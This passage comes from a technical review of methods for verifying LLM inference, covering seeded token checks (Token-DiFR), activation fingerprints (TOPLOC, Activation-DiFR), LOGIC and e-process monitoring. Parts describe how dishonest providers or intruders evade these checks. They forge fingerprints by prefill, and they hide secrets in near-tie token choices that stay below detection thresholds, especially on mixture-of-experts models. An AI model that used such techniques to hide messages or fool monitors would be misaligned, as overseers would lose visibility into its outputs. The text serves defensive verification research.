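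At first, the replay matched only 90% and 87% of tokens, because in nine of the 48 texts it accepted a token that was only the beginning of the original one and then became misaligned with the text. Going back one step fixed all nine. Logging token IDs instead of text would avoid this problem.

For each model, three of the 24 texts, or 12.5%, matched byte for byte. vLLM itself had similar rates when it reran the same prompts with the same seed, reproducing 13% of texts from StableLM-2-1.6B and 7% from SmolLM2-1.7B. Liu and Han attribute the mismatches to differences between bf16 kernels and to near-ties between tokens. The token match rates are consistent with this, since a text of 128 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, would match completely about 10% of the time if each token matched independently 98.2% of the time.

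## Comparing each token with what the seed should have produced

A simple count of matching tokens gives every mismatch the same weight, although a token that lost a near-tie is much weaker evidence of a fault than one the seed had all but ruled out. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each claimed token was from winning. Their method, Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference"), needs nothing from the provider except the text, the settings and the seed. The verifier rebuilds the noise from the seed, replays the output in one pass on a trusted copy of the model, and finds the token it would have drawn at each position. It then subtracts the claimed token's sum of logit and noise from the winner's. With logits zᵢ, noise gᵢ, temperature T and claimed token c, the score is

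δ = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T · gᵢ) − (z_c + T · g_c)

The score is zero when the claimed token wins, and it grows as the claimed token falls further behind the winner. Because T multiplies the noise and does not change the logits, scores from requests with different temperatures are comparable.

The table gives the scores for the earlier three-token example, in which the second token wins in both cases. The last column is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which does not depend on the seed.

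| Claimed token | Score, case A | Score, case B | Negative log of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.157 | 0.007 | 0.511 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Third | 1.649 | 1.499 | 2.303 |

A tiny rounding difference would explain a claim of the first token in case B, but it is a less plausible explanation in case A. Rounding would very rarely explain a claim of the third token in either case.

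### Filters, clipping and calibration

If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter has removed the claimed token, the score is infinite. Rounding differences can cause this even when the provider is honest. With top-p at 0.9, the probabilities of the example's first two tokens add up to exactly 0.9, so the verifier drops the third. If rounding lowers the provider's total to 0.8999, its filter keeps the third token, and the noise may select it. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, about 0.05% of honest tokens from two 8-billion-parameter models had infinite scores. When the provider secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits, the share rose to about 0.9%.

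A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so the verifier clips all scores at a maximum. Karvonen and colleagues set this maximum at a high percentile of the scores from honest runs. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting compressed weights, and the 99.999th was better for rare bugs. A well-chosen maximum could reduce the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

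With the maximum set at the 99.9th percentile, which was only about 0.12 to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, a wildly wrong token counts no more than a modest near-tie. Ten such tokens would add at most 0.00015 to the average of a 10,000-token batch. A low maximum therefore suits faults that affect many tokens slightly, but it would miss a provider who rewrites one sentence.

The verifier averages the clipped scores over a batch and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it first runs the claimed model on trusted machines, using every type of GPU and every arrangement it will accept. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a method that needs only one trusted set-up. The verifier makes a small deliberate change to that set-up, such as storing the KV cache in 8 bits, and treats anything worse than that change as a fault.

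For the inverse probability transform, which uses one random number u per position, the score measures how close u is to the claimed token's interval. If the token's interval runs from a to b, the score is

log[Φ((b − u)/σ) − Φ((a − u)/σ) + ε]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the typical size of rounding errors, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. In the earlier example, u = 0.599 selects the first token, whose interval ends at 0.6. With σ = 0.002, the bracketed term is about 0.69 for the first token, 0.31 for the second and nearly zero for the third. Rounding can only swap tokens whose intervals are adjacent in vocabulary order, however different their probabilities are.

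For any other sampler, the verifier can add small random errors to its own logits, run the sampler about 1,000 times, and count how often the sampler returns the claimed token. The verifier always needs the provider's version of the sampler, because implementations change. For example, vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes how vLLM has since rewritten its Gumbel-max kernel.

### What the tests found

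Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in nine configurations each. The reference was vLLM on an H200 GPU, at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. Four other honest configurations rounded differently because they used A100 GPUs, divided the model among four GPUs, or ran Hugging Face's library. The remaining four each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens each. They report about a million output tokens per configuration, the maximum under these limits, but their score tables cover between 380,000 and 810,000.

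The two smaller models had match rates of about 99%, above the 98% mentioned earlier, but some honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B fell below 98%. That model's match rate was 99.9% when the provider and verifier both used the reference set-up, 97% when the provider used an A100, and 95% with Hugging Face's library.

Karvonen and colleagues found that 76% to 85% of tokens still matched with the wrong seed, far more than the 20% to 24% that Liu and Han found. Their models' tokens were probably more predictable, so the noise changed them less often. Their results fit this explanation, since the match rate under a wrong seed was highest for the model with the most predictable tokens.

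The next table shows how well the score separated faulty from honest batches for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The values are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. They cover only thresholds that reject less than 1% of honest batches.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
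| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would reject many honest batches. A verifier who can tolerate few false alarms should plan on about 1,000 tokens. The test needs this many because most tokens from a slightly faulty model match the correct model's, and a matching token scores zero. Even with 4-bit weights, 92% to 93% of tokens matched.

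For the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault, including the wrong temperature. Whether the honest runs came from one set-up or several made little difference for these models, but it mattered a lot for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before clipping, that model's honest A100 run had an average score of about 0.02, the same as the run with an 8-bit KV cache on an H200. Its honest Hugging Face run averaged 0.06, slightly more than the run with 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of their main comparison, arguing that users must decide whether to accept such a large difference as rounding.

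Even without it, no number of tokens was enough to detect the wrong temperature. The fault produced smaller deviations on an H200 than honest inference does on an A100, and the test flags only unusually large deviations. When the provider and verifier had the same set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough. A verifier who knows the provider's hardware can therefore detect smaller faults with the same score.

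How the verifier combines the scores also affects which bugs it can detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the top two. Averaging all the scores failed to detect it for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but counting only the largest 0.01% of scores detected it perfectly in batches of 10,000 tokens. They also cite a real sampling bug, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

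With batches this large, the test checks the service as a whole and provides little evidence about any one reply. Comparing the model's internal values detects compressed weights within a few tokens but does not check the sampler.

### Why likelihood is weaker evidence

A verifier without the seed can still compute each claimed token's probability and average the negative logarithms, a measure called cross-entropy. This measure can miss a substituted token, as the last column of the three-token table shows. In case A, the seed selects the second token, but the first has a lower negative logarithm and so looks more normal. A provider who replaced the second token with the first would improve its cross-entropy, but its seeded score would rise from 0 to 0.157.

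Cross-entropy also doesn't show whether the provider used the right seed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.50 with the correct seed and 0.51 with the wrong one, and for the two Qwen models the averages were equal to two decimal places. But the Llama model's seeded score rose from nearly zero to 0.51 when the seed was wrong.

A provider can even tune cross-entropy to hide a fault, as in the temperature trick described earlier. Compressing Qwen3-8B to 4 bits raised its average cross-entropy from 0.38 to 0.40, and lowering the temperature to 0.89 then brought it down to 0.37. But lowering the temperature also raised the average seeded score, which is close to zero for honest runs, from 0.05 to 0.06, so the trick made the provider slightly easier to catch with this score.

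Cross-entropy also depends on the content of the text. A list of consecutive numbers is much more predictable than a list of random ones, so an honest provider's average cross-entropy changes with what its customers ask for. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting faults such as compression takes five to ten times as many samples with cross-entropy as with the seeded score.

It is still worth computing because it takes almost no extra computation once the verifier has the logits. In the pooled test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected the temperature of 1.1 that the seeded score missed, because a higher temperature directly raises the share of improbable tokens.

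### Auditing public services at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no noise, so an outsider can apply Token-DiFR to any provider of an open-weight model without knowing a seed. Karvonen and colleagues note in the later conference version that this requires no cooperation from the provider. The score is the gap between the verifier's highest logit and its logit for the claimed token.

In November 2025, the team tried this on five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each the same 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens per company. For comparison, they ran four versions of the model themselves: the original in bf16, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit KV cache and one with 4-bit weights.

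Groq's score fell between those of the original and the version with an 8-bit KV cache, which fits the near-original quality Groq advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights, and its score was close to that of the 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the verifier's reference, but not that it runs a worse model. The verifier needs the exact input tokens to distinguish a different prompt from a worse model.

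Greedy audits provide little evidence about ordinary traffic, most of which uses a higher temperature. A provider can see the temperature in each request, so it could run the advertised model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests. A greedy audit would also miss a faulty noise generator, and it can't show whether the provider tried 1,000 seeds and kept the best reply. With recorded seeds, a verifier can check any logged request afterwards, so the provider doesn't know in advance which requests will be checked.

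### Adding up evidence over many replies

The risk of a false alarm accumulates when a verifier monitors a service for months. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of at least one. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm only delays the first false one, and it makes gradual cheating harder to detect.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues test for hidden messages with an e-process, a running total of evidence that the verifier can check after every reply without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

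The method relies on where mismatches occur. Between 10% and 40% of honest tokens differed from the replay at positions where the two highest sums of logit and noise were closest, but fewer than 0.1% did where the highest sum had the widest lead. The verifier therefore uses seven thresholds, ranging from zero to about 2.2, and checks whether each reply contains a mismatch at a position where the lead was at least as large as each threshold. Checking only whether a reply contains any mismatch would be nearly useless, since up to 87% of honest replies contain one.

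Calibration uses two separate sets of 125 honest replies. The verifier uses the first set to choose the seven sizes and the second to estimate how often an honest reply gives a "yes" to each question. Because 125 replies may by chance contain too few "yes" answers, the verifier replaces each observed rate with an upper limit q. The chance that any of the seven limits is too low is at most 0.5%.

For each question, the evidence starts at 1. After each reply, the verifier multiplies it by

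1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The number λ determines how strongly the evidence reacts, and the verifier computes it from earlier replies only:

λ = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)), limited to the range from 0 to 0.5/q

Here r is the share of earlier replies with a "yes", adjusted slightly so that the first few replies don't push it to 0 or 1. While r is at or below the honest limit, λ is zero and the evidence stays the same. The verifier averages the evidence for all seven questions and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

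Suppose that q is 10% and that 20% of earlier replies gave a "yes". Then λ is about 1.11, so a "yes" doubles the evidence and a "no" multiplies it by 0.89. If the true rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, or 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. If the true rate is 20%, the evidence typically grows by about 4.5% per reply. If the other six questions show nothing unusual, the evidence from this one must reach about 1,400 to bring the average across all seven to 200, which takes around 160 replies.

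The false-alarm limit holds because the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, can't go into debt and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 200 dollars and does so with probability P. The expected final amount is then at least 200P dollars. No stopping plan can raise that expected amount above the starting dollar, so P is at most 1/200, or 0.5%. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds for any number of games. Adding the 0.5% risk of faulty calibration gives a limit of 1% for the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts. The limit holds even if the tokens within a reply are not independent.

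The guarantee requires future honest replies to resemble the calibration replies. A new kind of customer, a software update or different hardware can break this assumption. The server must also be trustworthy during calibration, because any tampering already under way would count as normal.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each of four models. An intruder who didn't know the seed set off the alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An intruder who knew the seed could limit the changes to near-ties, where rounding alone might have had the same effect. The table shows how many streams with this second intruder set off the alarm at three levels of intruder activity.

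| Model | Type | Least active | Middle | Most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The e-process missed nearly all of this activity in the two mixture-of-experts models. Their honest replies contain more mismatches, even where the winner has a wide lead, so the limits q are high and a careful intruder can stay below them. The undetected changes carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Stealing a whole model at that rate would be slow, but a short secret could still leak.

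No honest stream set off the alarm. This is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials, because all the streams for a model reuse the same 250 replies. The experiment also used a single sampling seed, so a service that gives each request its own seed should calibrate with separate seeds too.

The failure of a simpler rule shows why careful accounting is necessary. Using a classification by Rinberg and colleagues, the team also tried raising an alarm at the first token that was both unlikely under the seed and low-ranked by its logit. This rule raised alarms in at least 98% of honest streams, because Gumbel noise sometimes legitimately selects a low-ranked token, and a rounding mismatch at such a token meets both conditions. It never detected the intruder who didn't know the seed.

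### Draft models, required formats and closed weights

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The speedup depends on the drafting method and the workload, as vLLM (2026) found in tests on AMD chips. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding because the version of vLLM they used, 0.10.0, did not yet support it.

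The standard method accepts or rejects each proposal at random. If the large model gives token i a probability of pᵢ and the draft model gives it dᵢ, the server accepts a proposed token i with probability min(1, pᵢ/dᵢ). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, pᵢ − dᵢ). The two routes together produce token i with probability

min(dᵢ, pᵢ) + max(0, pᵢ − dᵢ) = pᵢ

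so the text still follows the large model's distribution. The documentation in vLLM's *speculative decoding* calls the method lossless in this sense, up to rounding. But the seed no longer selects the same token as before. Suppose that in case A of the three-token example, a draft model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Using the same noise, it proposes the first token, and the server accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%. An ordinary Token-DiFR check expects the second token and counts the honest provider's choice as a deviation of 0.157.

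Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, showed that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model using standard speculative decoding gave three different answers to one question, depending on the draft model. They removed this dependence by using the same Gumbel noise to sample tokens from both models. The server always outputs the large model's token, and the draft saves time only when the two models' tokens match. In case A, the server would discard the draft's first token and output the second, as it would without a draft model, so Token-DiFR works unchanged.

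This makes drafts slightly less successful. With the standard method, the share of accepted drafts is the overlap of the two distributions, which is 80% in the example. With shared noise, the share is

Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, dᵢ/dⱼ)

which comes to 78.3%. The worst case for an overlap of 80% would be 66.7%, but in the Gemma tests, shared noise often came close to the best possible rate. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the idea to several drafts at once. Song's system also selects every token from the large model's logits and the seeded noise, and it accepts a draft up to the first token that differs from this selection. It rules out the standard method, because the large model's logits and noise alone do not determine that method's output. Rounding differences at near-ties remain either way.

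For providers who keep the standard method of speculative decoding, Karvonen and colleagues propose recording whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement, or a bonus token that the large model adds when it has accepted a whole draft. vLLM's *rejection sampler* distinguishes the same three cases. The verifier would run both the draft model and the large model and compute how likely the claimed token was in the recorded case. The proposal is only a sketch, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version.

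Constrained decoding, which forces a reply into a format such as JSON, causes a similar mismatch because the server blocks the tokens at each position that would break the format. If it blocked the second token in case A, an honest sampler would choose the first, and a verifier who didn't know about the block would again count a deviation of 0.157. The record must therefore contain the format rules and the program that turns them into blocked tokens. In Song's system, the published commitment to the model covers that program, and the customer's format rules are part of the public request.

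Token-DiFR also requires the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song notes that customers of a closed service have none of these. The provider can use the method to find faults in its own servers, but customers would have to rely on the provider or on an inspector with access to the weights.

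## Fingerprints of a model's internal activations

A verifier that compares tokens under a shared seed can need a thousand tokens to expose a compressed model, because most of the tokens match anyway. The compressed model's internal values, called activations, differ slightly from the original's at almost every position. A provider can therefore send the text with an activation fingerprint, a short summary of these values, which the verifier compares with the activations from its own replay. A natural choice is to summarize the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes a token's logits. In Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 numbers, so sending all of it would take about 8 kilobytes per token.

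### Recording only the largest values

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, cut this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the full size. Their method works as follows:

1. The provider generates the text as usual and keeps the last hidden layer's values for each group of 32 new tokens.
2. It finds the 128 largest values in the group and notes the position of each.
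3. It computes a polynomial that passes through these 128 points and sends the coefficients with the text.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and the text through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass and finds the 128 largest values in each group.
5. It enters the positions of these values into the provider's polynomial, which returns the provider's values.
6. It compares the two sets of values and rejects the text if they differ by more than fixed thresholds.

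The polynomial stores positions and values together. For example, suppose the provider's two largest values are 9 at position 2 and 3 at position 5. The line y = 13 − 2x passes through both points, so the provider sends only 13 and −2. The verifier gets 9 by entering 2, and 3 by entering 5. If the verifier's second-largest value is at position 4 instead, the line gives 5, which is unrelated to the provider's value at that position.

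A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients. TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic so that each coefficient fits in two bytes, and two more bytes store a divisor for this arithmetic, for a total of 258 bytes. Storing the positions and values separately would take about twice the space.

In step 6, the verifier compares the exponent and mantissa of each floating-point number. For example, 20 is 1.25 × 2⁴, so its exponent is 4 and its mantissa is 1.25. The verifier counts how many exponents match, then computes the mean and median difference between the mantissas. In an example from the documentation for *TOPLOC*, the software Prime Intellect released, every activation grows by 1%, but all the exponents still match and the mantissas differ by an average of one to two steps.

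Large values suit this purpose because changing the order of addition barely affects them in relative terms. The rounding error of a sum depends on the size of its terms and running totals, so when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the error is large relative to the result. If a different order shifts every sum by about 0.01, a value of 20 changes by about 0.05%, well under one bf16 step, but a value of 0.02 changes by about half. Values near the cutoff for the top 128 can still drop off the list, so the verifier has to accept a few mismatches.

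Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC correctly classified every run in the tests as honest or dishonest. Honest runs differed in GPU type, hardware configuration and the order of calculations, while dishonest runs used a different model, prompt or numerical precision.

Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, says checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with generation taking 10.2 seconds and the check 81 milliseconds. Batching narrows this gap, as it does for any check based on prefill.

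### Checking the work of strangers' computers

Prime Intellect built TOPLOC for cases where the trainer can't trust the machines that run the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Anyone with a suitable GPU could join and generate answers to the training problems, and trusted machines used those answers to update the model. Each worker sent TOPLOC fingerprints with its answers, and a trusted validator checked them by prefill. Workers built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, so their throughput fell by only about 1%.

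Because the fingerprints don't cover sampling, the team added three further checks:

- **Ending:** An answer must either reach the model's maximum length or finish with the end token, and the model must have given that end token a probability above 0.1. This discourages workers from saving money by stopping early.
- **Token probabilities:** In honest answers, most of the chosen tokens have a probability near 1. If a smaller model wrote the answer, a second peak appears near 0, at tokens the large model considers unlikely.
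- **Choice of problems:** A seed computed from the worker's address, the training step and the number of answers already submitted determines which problems the worker gets, so it can't pick easy ones.

These checks catch crude cheating but don't establish honest sampling. If the end token has a probability of 15%, a worker can always stop there and pass the check, though an honest sampler would stop only 15% of the time. If the probability is 5%, an honest sampler will sometimes stop there, and the validator will reject the answer. The seed in the third check determines the problems but not the random draws, so a worker could generate several answers to a problem and submit the one it prefers.

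A month later, Prime Intellect acknowledged in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) that the original TOPLOC could not detect changes in sampling or arbitrary text fed through the model. Version 2 adds reproducible Gumbel noise so that a verifier can also check which token the sampler should have drawn. It also handles models whose layers are divided among several workers. If the final result passes, the verifier accepts every worker's part. If it fails, the verifier replays the parts in order, finds the first faulty one and withholds that worker's reward.

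Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that the company used version 2 to generate four million answers on 1,253 GPUs. It penalised workers 37 times and counts all 37 as false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%. That is very low for such varied hardware, but it doesn't show how much cheating went undetected. The median check took one twenty-fifth as much computation as repeating the inference, a more useful figure for planning than the best case of one hundredth.

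### Projecting the activations at random

Karvonen and colleagues propose a different summary, Activation-DiFR, which uses all the values in a layer instead of only the largest. The provider and verifier share a seed for this purpose, separate from any sampling seed, and use it to generate the same random matrix P. The matrix has k rows and D columns, where D is the number of activations per token and k is much smaller. If the provider's activations are a and the verifier's are â, the provider sends the k numbers

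f = Pa

and the verifier computes the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

A large distance suggests that the two parties ran different models.

This works because random projections roughly preserve relative distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). The rows of P are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared distance between two projections is on average k/D times the squared distance between the full lists. For any one token, it typically differs from this average by a fraction of about √(2/k), which is 50% for eight numbers and 25% for 32. Sending more numbers or averaging over more tokens makes the comparison more reliable. Every activation affects every number in the projection, so a small change spread across the whole layer shows up even if the largest activations hardly change.

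The table shows how well the distance separated faulty from honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model in the study. The values are AUCs with false alarms limited to 1%, as in the earlier Token-DiFR table.

| Fault | 1 token | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.666 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.512 | 0.571 | 0.700 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
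| Wrong seed | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

Activation fingerprints from two tokens detect 4-bit weights about as well as Token-DiFR does with 300 tokens. The paper reports an AUC above 0.999 for two tokens, but as with Token-DiFR, this figure summarises performance across all thresholds. The AUC for detecting a wrong seed is also high, at 0.86, although activations computed from a given text don't depend on the seed. The honest runs came from several hardware set-ups and the faulty ones from a single set-up, so the classifier probably learned to recognise hardware. A verifier who wants few false alarms should plan on four tokens instead of two.

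Karvonen and colleagues also compared how much data the two kinds of fingerprint need. They varied the number of values per token and how many of every 32 tokens had a fingerprint, and counted one byte per value for both methods. The next table gives the smallest amount of data that detected an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of at least 0.999, again with less than 1% false alarms. The verifier always used an H200.

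| Model and provider's GPU | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation-DiFR needed half as much data as the other method when the verifier's GPU matched the provider's, and less than a quarter as much when it didn't. But mismatched GPUs affected how much data both methods needed far more than the choice of method did, so a verifier gains most by using the same hardware as the provider.

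### Comparing probabilities instead of activations

Both methods require access to values inside the inference engine. A provider without this access can send the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which common engines already report. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes such a system from Inference.net, a company that runs models on GPUs belonging to many owners. For each token, the provider sends the log probabilities of the top 20 candidates, rounded to the nearest thousandth. These compress to about 25 to 31 bytes per token, three to four times TOPLOC's standard 8 bytes.

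The verifier picks ten positions at random and computes its own top candidates there. It still has to process the text before each position, since the probabilities depend on it. It keeps the candidates that appear on both lists, pools their log probabilities from all the positions, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples,

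D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

and converts it into a p-value between 0 and 1. LOGIC accepts the provider if the p-value is at least 0.95.

That threshold would be far too high in an ordinary use of the test, where two independent samples from the same distribution would fall below it 95% of the time. It works here because the samples are not independent: both parties compute probabilities for the same candidates after the same text, so an honest provider's numbers are nearly identical to the verifier's. The p-value therefore serves as a similarity score, and the verifier has to measure the false-alarm rate separately.

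Singh tested LOGIC with 10,000 prompts on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten candidates at each of 40 positions. Honest providers with two types of GPU scored above 0.999, while a version compressed to 8 bits scored about 0.15 and a smaller 1-billion-parameter model scored about 0.006. The separation was complete, but the test pools the log probabilities and so loses information about which token each one belongs to. Singh recovers some of that information by also tracking the correlation between matching pairs. He concedes that a small model trained to imitate the large one closely might be harder to detect.

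### Does TOPLOC catch small changes?

The published results on TOPLOC conflict. Ong and colleagues report that it perfectly detects changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues write that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits.

Ong and colleagues applied fixed thresholds to their own selection of changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested 4-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache on three models, and they trained a classifier on TOPLOC's scores for each comparison instead of using the fixed thresholds. With these classifiers, TOPLOC also detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens. Its fingerprints therefore contain enough information to reveal quantisation. The weakness is using the same thresholds for every model, because a threshold loose enough for the noisiest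 honest set-up will miss small faults in a less noisy one.

Baser and colleagues also found that TOPLOC missed some attacks, catching 82.59% overall. It caught almost all of the altered prompts from its own paper, but did worse when they injected noise into the model or swapped names and adjectives in the prompt. They were promoting a competing method, for which they report 96.02%. Their comparison also lists a 0% detection rate for raw last-layer activations, which is hard to explain because they describe those activations as a high-accuracy upper bound.

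They argue that TOPLOC misses changes to early layers that preserve the final activations. But a change that preserved the whole last layer would also preserve the logits, so it couldn't affect the text. TOPLOC's weakness is that it records only about one in a thousand of the final activation values and tolerates deviations in those. A provider could stay within the thresholds while other values change enough to alter a token.

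The perfect score is therefore best read as a result about the changes that Ong and colleagues tested. A verifier worried about compression should set the thresholds using honest runs of the model it is checking, then test them against the mildest compression it wants to detect.

### A consistent text is not necessarily a sampled text

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that the claimed model has certain internal values when it processes a certain text. It would not show that the model's sampler produced that text, because text from any source can be run through the model afterwards.

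A provider that earns money by recommending a particular phone can write the recommendation by hand, run the prompt and the finished reply through the claimed model in a single prefill pass, and compute the fingerprint from that. The verifier does the same calculation and gets the same values. The forged fingerprint may even match better than an honest one computed during token-by-token generation, which rounds differently from prefill.

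Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". The fingerprint depends only on the model, the prompt and the text, so Activation-DiFR did no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed or temperature.

LOGIC has the same limit, although Singh presents it as resistant to cheating during generation. A provider can write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the claimed model over the finished reply. That pass yields both valid TOPLOC fingerprints and the log probabilities that LOGIC checks. Singh's tests didn't cover this attack, because the cheaters in them reported the cheaper model's own probabilities. TOPLOC's fingerprints also cover the generated tokens, as the INTELLECT-2 report and the released software show, although Singh argues that TOPLOC validates only prefill and so misses a provider who switches to a cheaper model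 after processing the prompt.

### When cheating would save little

Karvonen and colleagues reply that a provider who wants to save money gains little from such a forgery. To produce valid fingerprints, the provider has to run the claimed model on the whole text, which they argue takes as much computation and memory as it was trying to save.

The reply is sound for mild compression but too strong in general. The forger performs the same arithmetic as an honest provider but can do it by prefill, which the team expects to be three to five times as fast as decode. Suppose generating a text with the claimed model takes 1 unit of computing time, so the extra pass takes 0.2 to 0.33. If the forger generates the text with a compressed copy that takes half as long, the total is 0.70 to 0.83, a saving of 17% to 30%. With a small model that takes a tenth as long, the total is 0.30 to 0.43, a saving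 of 57% to 70%. INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities targets this second case, since the claimed model will assign low probability to some of the small model's tokens.

The provider must also produce a fingerprint for every reply before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it can run the claimed model only for the replies that will be checked. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) criticizes SVIP for this. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the provider computes a secret projection of the activations on request. Because the request comes after the reply, the projection doesn't tie the provider to the model that wrote the reply. *VeriLLM* avoids the problem because its commitments come before the choice of positions to check.

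Under these conditions, the computation needed to forge a fingerprint is a reason to believe that the advertised model processed the text, and it makes secret compression less attractive. It isn't a reason to believe that the text was sampled as stated. A provider who steers customers toward a sponsor, or an intruder who hides stolen data in word choices, isn't trying to save computing time, and forging a fingerprint takes them at most one extra prefill pass. If they change only the last sentence, they can reuse the stored values for everything before it and recompute only the end.

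Committing to a seed and checking the tokens close this gap, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes Reliquary, an open training network that does without fingerprints. Reliquary pays strangers to generate text using noise that a coordinator fixes in advance. The trainer already computes the logits to learn from the text, so it can check each token with almost no extra computation. Excluding tokens that were nearly certain, about 98.6% of tokens from machines running the model as specified matched the trainer's own choices. The match rate was 96% to 97% with 8-bit weights and about 85% with 4-bit weights, which is below the network's minimum of 90%. An 8-bit KV cache was almost impossible to detect from a single reply, with an AUC of 0.55. This is acceptable in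 Reliquary because the trainer replaces mismatched tokens with its own choices before learning from the text. A customer who has paid for the uncompressed model can't make that correction and would need either a fingerprint or many more tokens to detect the compression.

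## How far an accepted output can be from an honest sample

A verifier who knows the seed can reject any token whose Token-DiFR score, the amount by which it fell short of the winning token, exceeds a tolerance t. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the tolerance, the temperature and the model's probabilities determine how far a dishonest provider can shift the output without having a token rejected.

### From a tolerance to a limit

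Token c is admissible if

z_c + T · g_c ≥ maxᵢ (zᵢ + T · gᵢ) − t

This holds exactly when the token would win if its logit were higher by t. Raising the logit by t multiplies the token's weight, exp(z_c/T), by e^(t/T) and leaves the other weights alone. As *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) notes, Gumbel-max also works with weights that don't add up to one. If the token's probability is p, its weight rises from p to p·e^(t/T) and the total rises from 1 to 1 + p(e^(t/T) − 1). Therefore

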